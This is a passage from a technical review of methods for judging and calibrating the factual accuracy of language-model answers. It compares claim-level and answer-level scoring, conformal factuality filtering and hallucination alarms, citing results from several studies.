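Splitting the candidate answer into claims did badly on ASQA because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split them. The instructions for judging the whole text mentioned completeness, but the main instructions for splitting did not. Adding completeness to the splitting instructions did not close the gap in Zhang's smaller test with Claude Opus 4.6, where accuracy stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for the versions without splitting.

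These results show that listing an answer's claims works poorly for finding omissions. They provide little evidence about false statements, since the incomplete answers contained none. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were false, splitting the candidate was slightly better than not splitting it. Zhang also relabelled 60 candidates by hand, judging incomplete answers more leniently. Under these labels, splitting the candidate did better for all three judges, though only by one or two answers out of 60.

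*The Warrant Gap* provides a comparison on factual claims. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, mainly studied a rigid kind of splitting, in which a model looks for evidence on who, what, when, where, why and how. As a check, they also tried splitting into atomic claims:

| Claims and verifier | No splitting | Who, what, when and so on | Atomic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5PILS, Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 66.5% |
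| DP, Qwen3-4B | 57.9% | 41.5% | 57.4% |
| FEVER, Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 64.6% | 87.2% |
| SciFact, Qwen3-4B | 69.7% | 71.3% | 72.3% |
| 5PILS, Gemma2-9B | 74.8% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| DP, Gemma2-9B | 61.9% | 66.3% | 64.2% |
| FEVER, Gemma2-9B | 88.7% | 61.1% | 93.3% |
| SciFact, Gemma2-9B | 76.1% | 68.6% | 73.9% |

FEVER contains short factual claims and SciFact contains scientific ones, while claims in 5PILS and DP need evidence from several documents. Dey and Collomosse conclude that the fixed categories cause the losses, not splitting itself. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that splitting into atomic claims makes verdicts more accurate. Atomic claims score higher than unsplit ones in four of the eight rows, and the averages are almost identical (73.9% and 73.6%).

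Splitting can still improve the evidence behind a verdict. When Llama-3.1-8B judged DP claims directly, 67.4% of its verdicts were correct, but its cited passage implied the claim in only 29.7% of the cases it called supported. With the fixed categories, accuracy fell to 51.4% while the share with adequate evidence rose to 72.5%. Across their tests, Dey and Collomosse recovered part of the lost accuracy by checking the extracted evidence against the full claim before giving a verdict.

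### Is there a uniquely correct split?

Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that each text has one correct list of atomic claims, so better decomposers may not resolve the disagreements above. They leave atomicity out of their tests because it has no clear endpoint. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim for each state, but one could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

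A filter for trivial claims might settle when to stop splitting an answer, but an argument from the 1970s suggests that we would still have to choose which claims to count. The argument comes from a debate about truthlikeness, or how close a false theory is to the truth. One proposal was to count a theory's errors, and the philosopher David Miller replied that the count depends on the vocabulary used to state the theory.

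Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "not hot, but rainy and windy" has one error, and a forecast of "not hot, not rainy and not windy" has three. The first seems closer to the truth.

We can also describe the same weather with the statements "it is hot", "it is hot if and only if it is rainy", and "it is hot if and only if it is windy". An "if and only if" statement is true when its two parts are both true or both false, so all three are true of the actual weather. The forecast "not hot, rainy, windy" gets all three wrong, because it combines rain and wind with a day that isn't hot. The forecast "not hot, not rainy, not windy" gets only the first wrong.

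| Statements counted | Errors in "not hot, rainy, windy" | Errors in "not hot, not rainy, not windy" |
|---|---|---|
| Hot; rainy; windy | 1 | 3 |
| Hot; hot if and only if rainy; hot if and only if windy | 3 | 1 |

Both vocabularies can describe the same eight kinds of weather, and each can be defined in terms of the other. For example, the second vocabulary can define "it is rainy": it is rainy exactly when "it is hot" and "it is hot if and only if it is rainy" are both true or both false. Logic alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either count.

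The usual reply is that some predicates are more natural than others. Rainy days resemble each other, and a rain gauge can detect them. Days that are "hot if and only if rainy" include hot, wet days and cool, dry ones, which have little in common. A well-designed decomposer would not produce claims using the second predicate, so the reply answers Miller's own example.

It helps less when both vocabularies are natural. Varga was born in 1921 and died in 1998, at the age of 77 if we ignore the exact dates. A biographer could give her years of birth and death, or her year of birth and her age at death. Each pair of facts implies the other. Compare the original biography, which gives 1931 and 1998, with one that gives 1931 and 2008:

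| Facts counted | Errors in "1931 to 1998" | Errors in "1931 to 2008" |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth, year of death | 1 | 2 |
| Year of birth, age at death | 2 | 1 |

The counts swap again, and this time both sets of facts are natural ones. A decomposer can avoid the problem by following the wording of the text, so that a biography with two dates yields two claims about dates. This convention is reasonable, and the prompts in these studies use roughly the same one. However, it means that two answers with exactly the same content can have different claim error rates because one gives an age and the other a date.

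Whether everything in a text is true does not depend on the vocabulary. Both forecasts and both biographies contain an error however one counts, as long as the claims together have the same content as the text. Miller's argument therefore applies to the claim error rate but not to the answer error rate. The answer error rate can still depend on the decomposer if answers are checked claim by claim. VeriScore left out 44% of the checkable details in the Copilot answers, and a decomposer that left out Varga's birth year would make her biography look free of errors.

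## Whether good calibration at one unit carries over to another

Suppose an answer makes two claims, and a method assigns a confidence of 0.1 to the true one and 0.9 to the false one. The average confidence is 0.5 and half the claims are correct, so the answer's score looks perfect when compared with the share of correct claims. But both claim scores are off by 0.9, and a reader who checked only the claim with the lower score would miss the false one.

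The error in an answer's average confidence is the average of the errors in its claim scores:

c̄ − ȳ = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the confidence in claim i, yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and c̄ and ȳ are their averages over the answer's N claims. Errors in opposite directions cancel, as in the example. Errors in the same direction remain, so a method that rates every kind of claim 0.2 too high also rates answers 0.2 too high. Good calibration for answers therefore rules out a general tendency to over- or underconfidence, but confidence in individual claims can still be poorly calibrated.

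### Calibrated claims in miscalibrated answers

Good calibration for claims doesn't guarantee good calibration for answers either. Suppose that half of a model's answers are about famous chemists and half about obscure ones, with two claims in each:

| Subject | Claim scores | Average confidence | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous chemist | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Obscure chemist | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 60% |

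Two-thirds of the claims scored 0.9 are about famous chemists, and all of them are correct. Of the other third, which are about obscure chemists, 70% are correct, so 90% are correct overall. If half the claims scored 0.5 are also correct, the ECE for claims is zero. Yet the method underrates every answer about a famous chemist by 0.1 and overrates the rest by the same amount, so the ECE for answers is 0.1.

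If a correct answer is one in which every claim is correct, the claim scores determine even less. When each claim i has a probability pᵢ of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct lies between

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) and min(pᵢ)

The chance is lowest when errors never occur together, and highest when they coincide as much as possible. For claims that are each 95% likely to be correct, the limits are:

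| Claims in the answer | Lowest chance that all are correct | If errors are independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

With two claims, the scores nearly settle the matter. With 20, as in the earlier example, they rule out only a chance above 0.95.

### How much of the difference comes from averaging

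*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* measured calibration for claims and whole answers on the same text. Seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families wrote biographies and answered questions from LongFact and WildHallucinations. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. In the study, a model is calibrated for claims if a fraction β of the claims with confidence β are true. An answer's confidence is the mean confidence of its claims, and a model is calibrated for answers if, on average, a fraction β of the claims in an answer with confidence β are true.

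The study compared five sources of confidence. Two are the sampling scores described earlier, which count how many of 20 new answers support a claim and differ in whether they include answers that don't mention it. For the other three, the researchers asked the model whether the claim was true, asked the same question with the topic as context, or asked for a rating from 0 to 10. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on biographies:

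| Source of confidence | ECE, claims | ECE, answers | Brier score, claims | Brier score, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from all samples | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.178 | 0.033 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.290 | 0.117 |
| True or false, claim alone | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.339 | 0.137 |
| True or false, with context | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.358 | 0.173 |
| Support, leaving out samples that don't mention the claim | 0.374 | 0.358 | 0.373 | 0.181 |

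The ECE is higher for claims in every row. Across the three smallest models, three question sets and five sources, it was higher for claims in 41 of 45 comparisons, and in the other four the difference was less than 0.01.

Averaging guarantees the fall in the Brier score. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so if all answers have the same number of claims, the Brier score for answers can't be higher than the one for claims. It would fall even with perfect calibration. Claims that have a confidence of 0.5 and are true half the time have a Brier score of 0.25, but with 20 such claims per answer and independent errors, the expected Brier score for answers is only 0.0125.

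By the same reasoning, if errors in 20 claims were unrelated, the 0.178 in the first row would have fallen to about 0.009. It fell only to 0.033, so some errors probably affect many claims in the same answer, as when a method assigns too much confidence to every claim about an obscure person.

Averaging doesn't always lower the ECE, as the example of the two kinds of chemist shows. But the ECE most likely fell from 0.100 to 0.056 because errors in opposite directions canceled out. In the other four rows, between 83% and 96% of the ECE remains after averaging, which suggests most of their errors are in the same direction.

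The finding that models are worse calibrated for claims than for answers is therefore partly a matter of arithmetic, and doesn't by itself show that models are especially bad at judging claims. The unit still matters when choosing a method, because the method with the best results on answers can be worse than another on claims. For Mistral-7B on WildHallucinations, the true-or-false question with context had the lowest ECE for answers, at 0.061, compared with 0.103 for support from all samples. For claims, its ECE was 0.206, compared with 0.127 for support from all samples.

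Averaged claim scores were also better calibrated than scores for the whole answer. On the Llama-3-8B biographies, ECE was 0.451 for P(true) on the whole answer, 0.374 for semantic entropy and 0.056 for averaged support. But the comparison favors averages, because the label is an average, whereas P(true) estimates the chance that the answer as a whole is true.

At the claim level, the most effective remedy was a weighted average of sampling support and the model's own rating, with weights that depended on how far the two disagreed. This lowered the ECE on these biographies from 0.100 to 0.041. A larger model helped only some methods. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the 70-billion-parameter version reduced the ECE of the ratings from 0.268 to 0.106 but left that of sampling support at 0.100.

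Calibration can also change within an answer. Amit and colleagues tracked it through long outputs that a program could check element by element. The ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end. When they corrected the scores by replacing each group of raw scores with its observed accuracy, the error was high at first and much lower later. A single ECE for all the elements would not show either trend.

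### The same answers scored by claim and by sentence

Bouchard and colleagues scored the same answers by claim and by sentence. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick on 500 biographies and 400 questions about science and geography. The table gives averages over the five models. "Support" is how strongly, on average, ten sampled answers support the claim or sentence. For "exact match", the model repeatedly answers a question based on the claim or sentence, and the score is the share of later answers identical to the first.

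| Result | Biographies, claims | Biographies, sentences | Science and geography, claims | Science and geography, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units judged correct | 71.6% | 44.1% | 70.9% | 52.1% |
| AUROC, support | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| ECE, support | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| ECE, exact match | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

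Stated confidence is much better calibrated for claims than for sentences, and the reverse is true of exact match. This is probably because neither score changes enough when the unit changes. On the biographies, accuracy was 27.5 percentage points lower for sentences than for claims, and the ECE of stated confidence was 0.24 higher. That is roughly the increase to expect if the models stated about the same confidence for both.

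Exact match probably gives low scores for either unit, because two answers seldom use identical words. Low scores happen to be appropriate for sentences, which are often wrong. But exact match doesn't identify the wrong sentences particularly well. Its AUROC for sentences in biographies was about 0.63, compared with 0.69 for support.

Two features of the experiment make sentences look worse. First, it excluded subjective claims. If Varga's biography had called her a brilliant teacher, that claim would not have counted, but the sentence containing it would still have needed support from Wikipedia. Second, the verdicts on sentences were less reliable. When GPT-4o rechecked samples of the verdicts, it agreed with 89% to 92% of those on claims but only 81.5% to 85% of those on sentences.

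The results also show that errors within a sentence were far from independent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies contained almost five claims per sentence, and 72% of the claims were correct. If errors were independent, about 20% of the sentences would have been entirely correct, but 46% were. Overlapping claims may explain part of the difference. The decomposer's instructions include an example in which one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes three claims that he was the Command Module Pilot, each with a little more detail. If he had not held that position, all three would have been false.

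Good ranking doesn't always carry over either. On the science and geography questions, support ranked claims better than a score based only on the absence of contradiction did, for all five models. But when Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores for each answer, absence of contradiction did better for all five. Its correlation with the share of correct claims was 0.34 to 0.58, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for support. One possible reason is that support falls when a sampled answer leaves a claim out. Some questions allow more variety in what an answer covers, which would lower an answer's average support without making it less accurate. On the biographies, support was better for both claims and answers.

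A badly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking claims. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For an average biography of 22 claims, this removes about five of the six false claims and about six of the sixteen true ones.

A fixed cutoff is less dependable. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that cutoffs for claim scores carry over well from one set of questions to another. For Llama 4 Maverick's biographies, the support score reached an F1 of 0.840 with a cutoff chosen on biographies and 0.812 with one chosen on science and geography. But the second cutoff did no better than accepting every claim, which would also have given an F1 of about 0.81 because about 69% of the claims were correct.

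### A claim-level method on trivia and misconceptions

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested a claim-level method on six models. GPT-4o-mini splits each answer into claims, and the score for a claim is

α × (share of sampled answers containing the claim) + (1 − α) × (verification score)

The verification score is a stated confidence for models such as GPT-4o and an average token probability for open models such as Llama 3.1. The researchers chose α separately for each model and question set where they had tuning data, and set it to 0 otherwise.

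One comparison method uses the average token probability of the whole answer. Another, temperature scaling, uses labelled examples to fit a single number that makes all those probabilities more or less extreme. The questions came from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

| Model and questions | ECE, token probability | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, claim method | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, claim method |
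|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.006 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.118 | 0.412 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.386 | 0.154 | 0.506 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

The claim method's ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o is the best result in the table, but the method was worse than plain token probability at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and its Brier score was worse (0.208 compared with 0.163). For Llama 3.1, the claim method was much worse calibrated than token probability on both sets of questions.

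Abbasli and colleagues attribute the failure on TruthfulQA to GPT-4o's confidence in false claims, but their own figures suggest the opposite. They also report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate as answers are added from most to least confident. This area was 0.002 for GPT-4o's claim scores on TruthfulQA. The grader must therefore have marked almost every answer as correct, so an ECE of 0.412 would mean that the scores were far too low. For Llama 3.1, the area was at most 0.007 with every method. A model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to have avoided nearly every misconception, so the grading may be at fault.

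The ECE rose from 0.006 to 0.412 partly because the source of confidence changed along with the questions. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's score used only the sampled answers (α = 1), while on TruthfulQA it used only stated confidence (α = 0). The comparison with token probability also changes both the unit and the source of confidence. These results are weak evidence for or against using claims as the unit, but they show that a very low ECE on one set of questions can be a poor guide to the ECE on another.

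### Why next-token training can calibrate meanings

Calibration for tokens can carry over to whole answers when an answer is one token long. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, for example, the probability of that letter is also the probability of the answer. For longer answers, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when training on next tokens also produces calibrated confidence in meanings.

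B-calibration relies on a function, B, that sorts every possible reply to a question into a class, much as semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. If the question is when Elena Varga was born, "1921" and "She was born in 1921" belong to the same class. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most likely class, which one can estimate by sampling many replies. The model is B-calibrated if its confidence matches how often that class is correct. For example, the most likely class should be correct for 70% of the questions on which the model's confidence is 70%.

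The theory's main idea is that a miscalibrated model could easily have done better in training. Suppose that a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text. The part of this loss that depends on the confidence is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 0.6, this would fall to

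−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

The change multiplies the probability of every text in the most likely class by about 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on the model's confidence, would lower the loss. They then assume, plausibly but without proof, that ordinary training already finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

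An adjustment may still be hard to learn because the model writes one token at a time. To make "1921" less likely as the eventual answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, which may be "She" or "Elena". This requires estimating at every step how likely the reply is to end up in the most likely class. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, the adjustment takes only a small extra calculation. They conclude that a model should be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the correct one.

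This leads to three predictions:

- Base models, which have had only next-token training, should be calibrated when they answer directly, in a word or a sentence.
- Later training with rewards or human preferences can break this calibration, because it minimizes a different loss.
- Reasoning before the answer can also break it, because the model often can't tell in advance what its reasoning will conclude.

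Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems, and sampled 50 replies to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Larger and more accurate models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

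Many of the models with later training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one trained to imitate good replies were better calibrated than one that also had preference training. Imitation training uses the same loss as next-token training, so this result fits the theory.

Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. On school maths problems, the most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of them. The same models were calibrated when they answered immediately, so the problems weren't the cause.

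The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small adapters for five Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated.

All these questions have one short answer, so the results don't show that confidence is calibrated for each claim in a biography. The theory does allow other ways of sorting replies, such as sorting biographies of Varga by the birth year they give. It would then predict calibration for the year if the model could estimate in advance how often it would write each one, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this. They also expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, because its questions differ too much from the training text. Most people also use models that have had further training.

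### Learning claim confidence from verdicts on answers

Further training can also improve calibration if the reward depends on confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with the reward

v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's stated confidence. The model does best by being right as often as possible and stating its true chance of being right.

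They also trained the model to state a confidence for each step of its solution, although they had correctness labels only for final answers. This can work because a solution with a wrong step usually ends in a wrong answer. One wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, but over thousands of problems the model can learn which kinds of steps tend to precede wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing the ratio of correct to incorrect output before and after removing or flagging output below a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds. On a set of difficult competition problems, the logarithm of this ratio rose by 0.806 when the model could decline whole answers, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. When it flagged individual steps instead, the logarithm rose by 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the model did learn something about steps from verdicts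 on answers, but the gain was much smaller than for whole answers.

The method would probably work less well for biographies. A wrong step in a proof tends to spoil everything after it, but Varga's birth year can be wrong while the other seven claims are right. One verdict on the whole biography therefore carries little information about each claim. Even in mathematics, the best way to combine the step scores during training depended on the unit. Taking the minimum gave better confidence in individual steps, while taking the product gave better confidence in whole answers.

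## Which unit suits automatic decisions to accept, check or reject

Software that acts on a confidence score needs a rule for turning it into a decision. Suppose that checking a unit costs c, that a check always reveals an error, and that an uncaught error costs L. If the unit has a probability p of being wrong, leaving it unchecked costs pL on average, so a check pays when

p > c / L

If missing an error is four times as bad as doing a check, the software should check every unit with more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

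In Varga's biography, the six claims scored 0.9 each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the two dates scored 0.5 each have a 50% chance. The software therefore checks only the dates and finds the false birth year. If it had only the mean confidence of 0.80, it would treat every claim as 20% likely to be wrong, check none and miss the error. Raising the penalty for an uncaught error from 4 to 6 would lower the threshold for checking to 17%, but software with only the mean would then check all eight claims, because it can't tell the two dates from the rest.

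| Scores available | Checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for each claim | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The mean for the answer | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The claim scores divided by ten | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The last row uses the badly calibrated scores from the first worked example. They give every claim at least a 91% chance of being false, so the software checks them all. But if it could check only two claims, it would need the scores only to rank the claims, and it would pick the same two dates.

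### When one score for the answer is enough

Some software can only send an answer or withhold it. If withholding an answer causes a loss of w and sending a flawed one causes a loss of F, the software should withhold when the chance of at least one error exceeds w/F. For Varga's biography that chance is 87% if errors are independent. Claim scores may help to estimate it, but once w and F are set, the decision depends only on that chance. If the loss instead grows with each false claim, the software needs the expected number of false claims, which for the biography is 8 claims times a mean error chance of 0.20, or 1.6.

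The rule for checking single claims also assumes that losses add up. Suppose that a flawed biography costs 20 however many errors it contains:

| Claims checked | Cost of checks | Chance that an error remains | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87% | 17.3 |
| The two dates | 2 | 47% | 11.4 |
| All eight | 8 | 0% | 8 |

Checking only the dates leaves six claims that could each spoil the whole text, so here it is cheaper to check everything.

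### Deleting claims until the rest is probably correct

Deleting the most doubtful claims makes an answer more accurate, as an earlier section described, but someone has to decide how many to delete. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the cutoff so that everything left in an answer is correct with a chosen probability, such as 80%. Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

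1. Collect a set of answers to use for calibration, split them into claims, and have people label each claim as correct or not.
2. Score every claim. The best scores in the study came from counting how many of five new answers contained the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, note the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only correct claims.
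4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up. This is the threshold.
5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score no higher than the threshold, and have a language model merge the rest into a paragraph.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in each of nine calibration answers score 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. For a target of 80%, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. The method then deletes both dates from Varga's biography, the true year of death as well as the false year of birth. For a target of 95%, the method would need a tenth score, but there are only nine, so it would have to delete everything.

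The guarantee follows from ranking the highest-scoring false claim from each of the ten answers. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its claim is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the method deletes it and every other false claim in the new answer.

This argument doesn't require the claim scores to be calibrated. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, although they would lead to far more text being deleted. The method scores and deletes individual claims, but it guarantees that 80% of whole answers will contain no false claim. It doesn't guarantee that a particular remaining claim has an 80% chance of being true.

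The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions. A method could meet an 80% target by reaching 95% on questions about famous chemists and 65% on questions about obscure ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees within groups of prompts.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelling the claims themselves. About a quarter of the biographies were free of error at first, and deleting around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For maths problems, deleting about a tenth had a similar effect. In the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method kept the claims about his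 career and books but deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations.

### Empty answers count as correct

An answer with no claims left contains no false claim, so it satisfies the guarantee. A system that returned empty answers to 90% of questions and false claims for the other 10% would meet a 90% target.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters for a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets, repeatedly setting the threshold on 30 and testing it on the other 30. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

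| Questions and target | Answers with any text left | Fully supported, of those | Fully supported answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no deletion | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Natural Questions, 80% | 79% | 78% | 62% |
| Natural Questions, 90% | 51% | 85% | 43% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 17% | 89% | 15% |
| HotpotQA, no deletion | 100% | 81% | 81% |
| HotpotQA, 95% | 36% | 95% | 35% |
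| TriviaQA, no deletion | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 51% | 96% | 49% |

With a 95% target on Natural Questions, about 98% of outputs counted as fully supported, but that includes the 83% that were empty. Users would have received a fully supported answer to 15% of their questions, compared with 65% if the system had deleted nothing. Of the non-empty answers, 89% were fully supported, which is better than with no deletion but below the target, which applies only when empty answers count. An earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), found two cases where only 78% and 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

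Part of this loss comes from the small calibration set. With 30 answers and a target of 95%, the threshold is the last of the 30 ranked scores, so a single false claim with a high score determines how much the system deletes from every answer. The scores were also crude, because they measured how closely a claim resembled a passage the search had found, and a claim with one wrong date can resemble its source very closely. Better scores would keep more text for the same target.

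### When the guarantee fails

The argument about ranks requires the new answers to resemble the calibration answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke this condition in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* In one test, they set thresholds using GPT-4's answers and applied them to Qwen3-4B's. The share of answers without a false claim could then fall below the target, especially for high targets and most clearly in mathematics.

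They also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with false ones that a model judged it might have written, and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but many more answers were then empty. An operator would also have to know in advance roughly how many such claims to expect.

In one experiment, a small classifier that checks whether a reference text implies a claim matched or outperformed large language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

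The same condition prevents a threshold's guarantee from carrying over to a new subject. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) points out that a threshold set on biographies has no formal guarantee for medical questions. It might still work there, but only a test on medical questions could show that.

### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting claims one at a time can leave an argument with a missing step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maths solution that states two expressions for the slope of a line and then sets them equal. Conformal factuality deleted the second expression and kept the step that sets "these" equal. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer follow the solution.

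They therefore require coherent factuality, which means that each claim must follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the claims it relies on. When the method deletes a claim, it also deletes every claim that depends on it. The threshold comes from the same ranking procedure, except that an answer counts as correct only if the remaining claims are both true and properly supported.

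One version adjusts each step's score by combining it with the median score of the steps built on it. On competition maths problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping about 80% of the claims. Deleting claims independently did not reach the coherence target.

The remaining text was also a more useful starting point. When the researchers asked a model to fill in the gaps in the shortened solutions, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% with a target of 95%. It fell only to 26% with independently filtered solutions.

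This approach suits proofs better than biographies. The graphs that Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, because a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their profession. GPT-4o also had difficulty drawing graphs for long solutions.

### Raising an alarm on one contradicted claim

An automatic system may also leave the text unchanged and flag the answer for review, but it then needs a rule for combining claim scores into a decision to flag. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, August 2026) introduced HallDetect, which flags an answer if the source text contradicts at least one claim more strongly than it supports that claim.

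HallDetect cuts the source document into pieces of five different sizes, at most 31 pieces in all. A small classifier compares each claim with every piece, and the claim's score is

(highest probability of support) − (highest probability of contradiction)

If all the scores are positive, HallDetect takes their geometric mean. If any score is zero or negative, the result for the whole answer is 0. An answer with a result below 0.5 triggers the alarm. Three invented answers of ten claims show how this differs from simpler rules with the same cutoff:

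| Claim scores | Mean | Minimum | HallDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.82, no alarm | 0.1, alarm | 0.72, no alarm |
| Nine at 0.9, one at −0.1 | 0.80, no alarm | −0.1, alarm | 0, alarm |
| All ten at 0.45 | 0.45, alarm | 0.45, alarm | 0.45, alarm |

The mean claim score hides a single contradicted claim, while the minimum is low whenever any claim is weakly supported. HallDetect allows some weak support but no contradiction. A claim the source never mentions scores near zero, so a tiny change in the classifier's output can determine whether HallDetect raises an alarm.

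Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect with the same classifier applied to the whole answer and the whole document at once. In these results, a compressed version of Google's Gemma 2 extracted the claims:

| Texts | Precision, whole answer | Recall, whole answer | Precision, HallDetect | Recall, HallDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Summaries with inserted errors | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
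| Dialogue summaries | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Biomedical answers | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

In the first row, for every 100 news summaries with an error, the whole-answer check flags 62 summaries and catches 52 of the errors. HallDetect flags about 149 and catches 96, so it requires about two additional checks for each additional error caught. Under the cost model, HallDetect is the better choice if missing a flawed summary costs more than about twice as much as checking one.

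The gain may not come from the alarm rule, because HallDetect also splits the answer and divides the source into pieces, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test other rules on the same claim scores. HallDetect's recall is high partly because it flags answers so readily. A method that compared each news summary with five alternatives had a recall of almost 1 and a precision of 0.57, not far below HallDetect's.

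False alarms also become more common as answers grow longer. If the classifier wrongly finds a contradiction in 3% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag 53% of flawless answers that contain 25 claims. Unresolved pronouns cause some of these mistakes.

### Making a doubtful claim vaguer

Deleting Varga's birth year also removes information the model does have about roughly when she lived. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained models to give a less precise answer instead of guessing or declining.

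The training data came from asking each model each question 20 times and finding the most precise value that at least 16 answers agreed on. Suppose that ten answers put Varga's birth in 1931 and ten in various years of the 1920s. No year or decade fits 16 answers, but all 20 agree on the 20th century, so the model would learn to give the century. If fewer than 16 answers agree at every level, it learns to say that it doesn't know.

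They score a correct answer by how much it narrows the possibilities. For dates, the score is

log(1000 / remaining years) / log(1000 / (1/365))

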